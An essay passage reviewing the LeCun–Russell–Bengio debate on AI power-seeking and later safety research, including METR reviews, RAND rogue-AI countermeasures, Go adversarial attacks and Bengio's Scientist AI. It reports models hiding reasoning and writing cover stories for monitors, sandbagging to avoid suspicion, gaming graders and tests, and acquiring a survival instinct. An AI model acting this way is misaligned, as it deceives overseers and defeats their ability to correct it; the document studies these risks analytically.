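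The most direct outside check on a developer's safeguards came in October from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had claimed in its August risk report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

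Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that it is very unlikely that severe misalignment runs through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. If this did happen, the report rates the resulting catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

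The low risk depended largely on the models being too weak to do catastrophic damage, and that may not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A safety case that relies on models being too weak to do such damage has to be replaced before they become capable of it, and METR's October review gave little reason to think a replacement was ready.

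Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Her sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't show what share of staff agreed with them.

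OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. LeCun could fairly point to holding back a model that nobody can control as a kind of safeguard. But Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills noted that unreleased models had caused some of the year's most serious incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

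These accounts fit poorly with LeCun's picture of a "fantasy world" in which brilliant engineers forget the brakes. The engineers at both companies know they need safeguards and have built many, but they can't tell how well those safeguards will work on the next model. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". People might then still be free to amend a machine's objective, but they wouldn't know that it needed amending.

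## Could other machines set the goals and stop one that went wrong?

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun offered a "partial list of escalating solutions" in case people's own safeguards failed. He argued that people could physically destroy a superintelligent machine, and that a second machine built solely to neutralise it "will win every time" if the two had similar computing resources. He later added that equally capable AI could set a machine's objectives. If any of these ideas works, people don't have to get every objective right themselves.

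### Physical attack

LeCun pointed out that a virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one. He wrote that physics limits even the most intelligent machine and that its size and needs leave it open to attack. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine would be invincible by definition, since any computer stops working if someone cuts off its electricity.

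But software can run in many places at once, in which case destroying one building achieves little. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that could survive without human maintainers and had spread around the world or was about to.

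One option was to explode nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold. Other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack, and the pulses could wreck power and communications that people needed to keep fighting the AI.

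Shutting down the internet looked little better. The United States might be able to disable the central servers that help translate website names into numerical addresses, but an AI could use the addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, along with undersea cables, satellites and private networks.

LeCun's argument is strongest for local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which Vermeer left out. These could work if people notice the danger while the machine is still in a few known places. A machine that understood this would have an instrumental reason to copy itself elsewhere early.

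### Police for machines

More than three years before the thread, LeCun had suggested building a second machine to destroy a rogue AI, in a Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious. He reasoned that engineers were already good at building narrow machines with superhuman abilities, such as a $30 toy that wins at chess. He argued that a narrow machine built to destroy a rogue AI would put all its resources into the fight, while the rogue would also need some for its plans for conquest. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quoted the post but accepted that it wasn't serious and didn't answer the suggestion.

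The argument depends heavily on both machines having similar resources. If the rogue AI spends half its computing power on other projects, a specialised opponent of equal size can use twice as much in the fight. But if the rogue has three times as much computing power as its opponent, it can spend half on other projects and still have one and a half times as much for the fight. It could also pause the other projects until it had won.

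Bengio inferred from Russell's joke about the NRA that Zador's armed "protector robots" could be misaligned too. LeCun answered that the "jurisdiction" of such police would be "strictly AI systems, not humans".

That limits whom the defenders are meant to act against, but somebody still has to define the limit and make sure the machine stays within it. A rogue AI would also be running on computers that people own and use. The "hunter/killer AI" that Vermeer considered would have to break into those computers, defeat the rogue AI there and remain under human control. Vermeer thought that defeating the rogue AI and remaining under control might be incompatible, because the restrictions needed for control could make the hunter lose to an unrestricted opponent.

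Vermeer also discussed "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and shut them down. Without one, people would have released another machine they couldn't switch off, one of the outcomes Russell wanted to avoid.

One of Vermeer's points supports LeCun's argument. A rogue AI might have to steal computing power one device at a time, while people could give the AI hunting it whole data centres. Vermeer thought this might make up for the restrictions, and considered AI tools highly speculative but more promising than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown. The advantage would be smaller against an AI that went wrong inside a company's own data centre.

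### A specialist at beating one opponent

The board game Go is a test of LeCun's claim that specialised machines beat general ones. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, only to beat KataGo, and the adversaries won games against it. These results are some of the best evidence for LeCun's side, although Russell was a co-author.

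The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing at the wrong moment, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers blocked passes of this kind, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

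Both adversaries play Go badly and lose to human amateurs. So a specialist can beat a much stronger general player with a fraction of its resources, which is more than LeCun needed for his argument. But the adversaries had advantages that a police machine might lack. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, and the network stayed the same throughout each match. The second adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs, which it had never trained against. A human expert who studied its games did learn to beat other programs, so those programs shared some of the weakness. If a company's own model went rogue, the company might have a copy to train the police machine against, but the copy would be a poor guide if the rogue model had kept learning.

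The adversary also lost many games before it learned to win. Those losses did no harm, but a police machine might get only one attempt. Even a 72% win rate is well short of "every time".

KataGo couldn't adapt while the researchers trained a program against it, which gave the program an advantage. A rogue AI could have the same advantage if the police machines stayed fixed after their makers deployed them. It could become the specialist by finding a simple trick that beat them.

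### Can the target learn to defend itself?

KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games from positions where an opponent was setting up the ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it beat the improved KataGo in 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: more of this training, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three. The table shows results with the Go program examining 4,096 positions per move. (Tseng and colleagues put the original adversary's share of computing at 10%, not 14%.)

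| Go program | Adversary's training computing, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the extra training | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo after 5 months of it | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo after about 17 months | 9% | 75% |
| Program trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Blocking any single known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as learning to block them. The nine-round program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo.

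Tseng and colleagues concluded that the balance favours attackers. This supports LeCun's case if police machines are attacking a rogue AI that can't adapt, but weakens it if the rogue AI is attacking the police machines.

Both sides might keep adapting. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence programs for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot took turns adapting over eight generations. The lead switched between attack and defence, and at one point the attacker began to target the new defence itself. Each machine had only one run, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

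Language models can also learn from an opponent that keeps changing. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacker model and a defender model against each other. This gave useful but incomplete protection. The success rate of one standard method for getting round a model's safety training fell from 45% to 7.2%, and that of another from 61.6% to 25.3%.

### An AI that sets the objective

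Bengio worried that AI might become clever enough to foil people's attempts to give it a harmless objective. LeCun replied that people could then build "similarly-powerful AI systems to set those objective functions", and compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Bengio had helped invent.

A GAN trains two neural networks together. The generator produces, say, pictures of faces, and the discriminator scores how likely each picture is to be a real photograph. The generator learns to get higher scores while the discriminator learns to spot fakes. Nobody has to write down what makes a face look real. By analogy, an AI judge might learn to recognise good behaviour without a written definition.

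But the discriminator learns from a large collection of real photographs. An AI judge would need a similar collection of examples, including examples of good behaviour in situations that only a superintelligent machine could create. Somebody would also have to choose the judge's objective.

Bengio's objection was more technical. He began with actor-critic learning, in which one part of a system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward. The critic's predictions tend to be biased, he wrote, so the actor doesn't treat them as its objective. In the version he described, the actor learns from the difference

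R − b

where R is the reward it really received and b is the critic's prediction. Suppose that one action earns 10, another earns 12, and the critic predicts 11. The differences are −1 and +1, so the actor shifts towards the second action. If the critic wrongly predicts 9, the differences are +1 and +3. The second action still comes out ahead by 2, and over many trials the actor learns the same lesson, though perhaps more slowly. The critic's mistake does little harm because the real reward decides which action is better. If the critic's score replaces the real reward, the actor learns the critic's mistakes as well.

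He then pointed out that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work. If D(x) is the discriminator's score for an output x, and p(x) is the probability that the generator produces it, the generator is trying to maximise its average score:

p(x₁)D(x₁) + p(x₂)D(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)D(xₙ)

The generator can maximise its average score by producing the highest-scoring output every time. With three possible outputs that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an even mixture averages 0.8, while the first output alone averages 0.9. This is what Bengio meant by converging to "a single mode". Designers can prevent it by also rewarding variety, which Bengio called entropy maximisation. With a moderate reward for variety, the generator might produce the three outputs about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

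The two problems are worse together. Suppose a discriminator correctly scores 100 good outputs at 0.9 each but gives one bad output 0.95 instead of 0.1. Its average error is less than 0.01, yet a generator trained to maximise the discriminator's score will produce only the bad output.

LeCun could fairly reply that a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest output, so it would soon learn to give bad images low scores. But it can do this only because it has real photographs for comparison. An AI judge might also miss the same things as the machine it judges. The ring attack worked on several Go programs from different developers, and a version of it worked even on the one with a different type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the programs shared this weakness because they were trained by self-play.

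### Learning to please the grader

Developers already use a version of LeCun's idea. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a language model that exploits the biases of such reward models and hides this. They trained it to do so to give other researchers practice in detecting the behaviour. It therefore shows that a model can behave this way, but not that one will without being deliberately trained to.

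In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a similar tendency in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to have it. As long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves the same as one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell these two kinds of model apart, the researchers gave two copies of the model different beliefs by training them on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish their task without it.

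The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

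The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership preferred that it finish the task. This gives LeCun's view some support, because a grader with the right standards seems able to produce good behaviour. But the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. In another test, a late version asked for a random odd number found stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

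The researchers checked their method on models deliberately trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Most of this evidence comes from programming tasks, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI would normally add before release.

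Højmark and colleagues cite related signs in other models. In a test by METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what a secret set of tests contained. Anthropic reported that a model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

LeCun's natural response would be to correct the grader and retrain the model. Højmark and colleagues warn that this might change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model would then behave well under the new grader, but it would still be doing whatever it believed the grader rewarded, which is why it behaved badly under the old one.

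## How the exchange has been cited, and where its participants stand now

Ben Pace published an archive of the thread in October 2019. Readers had no experiments on shutdown or reward-seeking in capable models to consult, so they judged the exchange mostly as a conversation. Pace opened with "Major respect to all involved" and praised Bengio's facilitation. A LessWrong moderator added the post to the site's curated list, partly because it seemed to be "a real conversation" and partly to bring in views from outside the forum.

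One reader instead saw "a lot of talking past each other", and thought Pace had oversold some comments on a Facebook link by calling them a debate. Pace replied that it was a bare minimum of a debate, but that he had never before seen these people really have this conversation. Two other readers wrote that they had been screaming internally as they read. A forum regular warned that such sniping would make it harder for researchers with different approaches to share the site.

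The most useful comment matched LeCun's five points to research that people worried about AI were already doing:

| LeCun's point | Existing line of research |
|---|---|
| The robot can be turned off once the coffee arrives | Systems that care only about a limited task or the near future |
| Designers will include safeguard terms | Limiting what an AI does and teaching it to follow norms |
| Designers can add new terms later | Corrigibility, or getting machines to accept correction |
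| Machines are open to physical attack | "Boxing", or confining an AI to hardware and channels that people control |
| A second machine can defeat the first | Using AI systems to help make other AI systems safe |

The commenter called all five ideas reasonable on their face but much harder than they looked, and complained that LeCun was discouraging people from working on them. Another reader found the comparison too generous, since training one AI to help supervise another is very different from building a machine to destroy a rogue one. The researchers were trying to find out how to do the things LeCun expected engineers to manage when the time came.

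Other readers tried to explain why neither side had moved. One thought LeCun trusted engineers to build something, fix what went wrong and work out the theory afterwards, while Russell wanted a theory first. Another pointed to LeCun's earlier quarrel with the researcher Ali Rahimi, who had compared machine learning to alchemy. LeCun had replied that this attitude once led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. This reader accepted that LeCun's record gave his instincts about AI progress some weight, but didn't think being right about progress was good evidence of being right about safety.

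A third noted that everybody thinks their own job is the hard one. Safety researchers say that nobody can "just add safeguards", and AI researchers say that nobody can just build a superintelligence, so neither complaint is much evidence about whether there is a crisis. Someone replied that the causation could run the other way, because people who think safety is trivial don't choose to work on it.

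### Turner's review

LessWrong later held a vote on which posts from 2019 deserved a place in a book. Rob Bensinger nominated the archive, suggesting it might help newcomers learn what leading researchers thought. Alex Turner argued against including it. He called the debate historically important but thought it would disorient newcomers, and he didn't find it particularly illuminating. Pace agreed that it belonged in the public record but not in the book.

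Turner's main complaint was that the speakers had not identified the question they should have been debating. They first needed to specify the environment and what sort of objective the agent may have. They could then have asked how likely it is that seeking power is optimal or, depending on how they expected things to go wrong, how likely training is to produce an agent that seeks power. Because they did not do this, Russell could be right about his toy model and LeCun could be right about what engineers would build without contradicting each other.

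This is a good diagnosis, although "no one realizes" is too strong. Zador was making a claim about probability when he called the murderous scenarios a set of measure 0, and LeCun ended by saying that they disagreed about the risk of an accident. But neither specified a distribution of objectives or environments. Turner's theorems addressed the first version of his question. The second version has held up better, since he later stopped believing that optimal policies are very informative about real machines.

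Turner had also annotated the whole debate in a Google document, mostly to check whether each step followed from the last. He later lost access to it, apparently along with a university email account.

### What scholars use it for

The op-ed and the thread contain different arguments, but citations can obscure the difference. In the introduction to their paper on optimal policies, Turner and colleagues described the fear that intelligent agents will seek power, then raised the possibility that people have this fear only because they anthropomorphise AI. They cited the op-ed and the thread together for that possibility.

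The op-ed does make that argument, but the thread is an odd source for it, because Russell and Olds argued the opposite there. Even LeCun's comments mostly disputed whether designers would leave out safeguards, rather than whether a machine without them would resist shutdown.

LeCun later returned to the op-ed's version of the argument. A blog post, *AI, domination, and moral character*, quotes him telling the Financial Times that "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", and that the two are not linked even in humans, with Einstein as his example. The quotation repeats the first step of the 2019 argument but does not address Olds's reply that a machine might seek power without desiring it. The blogger was scornful of a further suggestion about moral character, because people had so easily got around the safeguards of language models.

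Outside research, people have shared the thread as an introduction to the subject. The French copy on Parlons Futur adds notes for lay readers, including an explanation of Markov decision processes.

Such notes might have helped some experts too. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". The least concerned respondents also tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But the survey was small, and the correlation doesn't show that learning the term makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. LeCun could state the argument well and still wasn't persuaded by it.

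### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio did not start campaigning about AI risk after the thread or after reading Russell's book. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he had read and evaluated *Human Compatible* before publication. He understood its argument intellectually, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and expected large social benefits to come first. He also thought it would be difficult to design safety mechanisms for machines that nobody yet knew how to build, an objection close to LeCun's complaint about the sex of angels. So when Bengio wrote in the thread that it was "not too early" to think about these issues, he was content to leave most of that work to others.

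ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's estimate of how soon human-level AI would arrive. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had spent over two years on a method for making neural networks reason deliberately, and then GPT-4 improved at reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

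He also accepted an argument from Geoffrey Hinton that human-level machines would not stay at human level, because computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can. People speak at about 39 bits per second, and an ordinary gigabit connection is about 25 million times as fast. He noticed how cheaply someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, or retrain a harmless model for a malicious purpose. After reading more about safety, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

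Russell made the same argument in 2023 as in 2019. Bengio had changed his mind mainly about how soon the issue would matter, and therefore about whether researchers could safely wait to address it. Both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but LeCun refused to.

Bengio has since criticized his earlier thinking more harshly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter from October 2026, he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Even if he is right about his motives, that isn't evidence of how large the danger is, since people can also have motives for alarm. He had allowed for that in the 2023 essay, where he wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

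By September 2026 Bengio was himself making the argument he had once summarised on Russell's behalf. "Nobody gives the system that survival goal," he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, but staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are steps towards almost any other goal. He added the imitation of human writing as a second cause, which nobody had raised in 2019. He presented both as hypotheses about recent incidents, and suggested that the misbehaviour could get worse as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

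### An AI without goals

Bengio's remedy is to build a highly intelligent system that isn't an agent. He and his colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to develop it. An overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) breaks agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero aims to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence.

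Russell's coffee robot has the goal of fetching coffee, can press a button that disables the human, and can work out that pressing it would help it deliver the coffee. A Scientist AI could also work out that disabling the human makes delivery more likely, and would say so if asked, but it would have no button to press and no preference about whether the coffee arrives.

It is difficult to keep a predictor from acquiring a goal during training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues argue formally that it can be done. They would train the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that a statement is true given the data. Each statement in the data comes with its context, so the predictor can, for example, distinguish "someone wrote that the bank is safe" from "the bank is safe". They argue that such a system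 could honestly predict what agents will do and what the consequences will be, without choosing its own outputs to cause any particular outcome.

If developers reward a system whenever its published forecasts come true, it may learn to predict that a shaky bank will fail, because the prediction can start a run. If they instead reward it only for matching data that its answer can't affect, it gets no reward for causing a run. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) identifies the danger as systems that become goal-directed, without anyone intending it, because they imitate people and optimise for outcomes.

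A machine that only answers questions doesn't fetch coffee, though, and most companies want machines that do things. Bengio conceded to the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he could have explained this better. In the short term, he said, a company could use the predictor to check an ordinary agent, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. The company would allow the action only if

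Pr(harm | action) < ε

where ε is the highest risk it will accept. The predictor would easily stop a coffee robot from disabling a human, but the check would let Zador's forcefield through unless someone had listed loss of the off switch as a kind of harm. Mallah's "too many caveats" come back here in a milder form, because people have to name the harms in words but don't have to write a formula for each.

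*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a more technical objection. Conditional probabilities describe which things occur together, but can't by themselves show what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm, but smashing the barometer won't prevent the storm. Systems usually learn what causes what by acting and observing the results, as in reinforcement learning, which Bengio wants to avoid. A predictor could learn a good deal from written accounts of other people's experiments, but it is less clear whether that would be enough for actions nobody has tried, where a guardrail matters most.

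Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. According to his October letter, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. In the same letter, he urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, arguing that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough.

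### LeCun's answer to Bengio

Bengio presented his idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. LeCun, who was also there, objected in a post that is reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). "I completely disagree with the whole premise," he wrote, arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He recommended the exact opposite, the objective-driven design with guardrails that he had described in 2025.

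LeCun and Bengio were partly using "objective" in two different senses. A weather model has an objective in the sense that its makers trained it to reduce its errors, but it doesn't try to change the weather. Bengio's predictor would have this kind of objective, so LeCun's premise doesn't rule it out, and weather forecasts show that such a system can be useful. LeCun's argument is stronger for machines that act, because a household robot has to prefer some outcomes to others. Bengio plans to supervise such machines, which would leave their goals in place.

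LeCun's recommendation would also have alarmed Russell in 2019, because a machine that can do nothing but pursue the goal it was given closely matches the coffee robot. Its safety would then depend entirely on the guardrails, which LeCun himself considered an unsolved problem.

LeCun and Bengio did agree that today's language models are, in LeCun's words, "intrinsically unsafe". LeCun's reason was that they have no objectives and "merely emulate" the people whose text they learned from. Bengio agrees that they imitate people, but his September essay adds that developers then reward them for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. A model trained this way behaves as if it were pursuing whatever earned the reward. This describes current agents better than LeCun's account does, and it fits the finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that o3 sided more with its grader as training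 went on.

Fadi Daou, the director of an ethics organisation, discussed the future of AI with both men and wrote about it in *Safety vs Innovation?* (2026). LeCun was offering his architecture as a way to make AI safe, so the title doesn't quite describe their disagreement about design.

LeCun had left Meta by then. At the same summit he said that machines would surpass human intelligence in all domains "at some point", though possibly not in his lifetime, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). The year before, he had thought that new architectures could produce human-level AI within five to ten years. He compared future machines to a politician's or professor's staff, who may be smarter than their boss but still follow the boss's instructions. However, human staff need their salaries and fear the law, and in 2019 LeCun had used these instrumental goals to explain why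 people behave.

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about them. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the incidents totally preventable and blamed the companies for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run tests.

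Russell could agree with the first of those quotations, because he has always argued that a machine can do harm by doing what people asked. LeCun may also be right about the sandboxes. But in 2019 he had argued that only very incompetent people would leave out adequate safeguards, and he was now saying that some of the world's best-funded AI companies had done so. The remaining reassurance is that the agents were too weak to do worse. Park (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* that LeCun, in Seoul later that month, dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, arguing that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that progress will be too gradual for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a milder verdict than "intrinsically unsafe".

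### Zador, Rossi and Russell

In 2024 Zador was the last of fifteen authors on *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault and colleagues), which proposes that engineers look to the brain for ways to make AI safe. It starts from the premise that humans cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without too much danger, and cooperate. Its suggestions include copying the brain's architecture, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine what happens inside artificial networks.

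The paper's position is in slight tension with the op-ed, which argued that the drive to dominate came from human brains and that machines were safer because they had not evolved. An engineer who copies the brain will want its cooperation without its ambition, and would need to know where in the brain each comes from. The two positions are still compatible, because the op-ed made an exception for drives that people build in. Zador's name on the paper shows that he takes the technical problem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a takeover is.

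Rossi has kept to her middle position. In 2025 she led a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of AI research. About 70% of the researchers it surveyed opposed halting work on human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. In October 2026 Zazoom ran an interview with her under the headline *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell’IA* (2026), or "Whoever can build trust will win the AI challenge." In a November headline, *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell’Ai è impossibile ma si può integrare la governance* (2026), an IBM executive named Rossi, presumably her, was reported as believing that slowing AI development is impossible but that governance can be built into it. If this is the same Rossi, she now disagrees with Bengio about a slowdown, although in 2019 both thought value alignment needed much more research.

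Russell has become more alarmed. In June 2026 he warned of human extinction and said that humanity was losing control of AI, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). In November he told a conference in New Delhi that AI systems that learn from humans are picking up the human survival instinct. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports his view that this instinct would give them a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat.

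This differs from the coffee robot argument. In the thread, Russell said the dangerous behaviours "have nothing to do with putting in emotions of survival, power, domination". An instinct copied from human writing would give a machine a reason to protect itself even when it had no task to complete, so LeCun's first point, that the robot can be turned off once it has delivered the coffee, would no longer apply.
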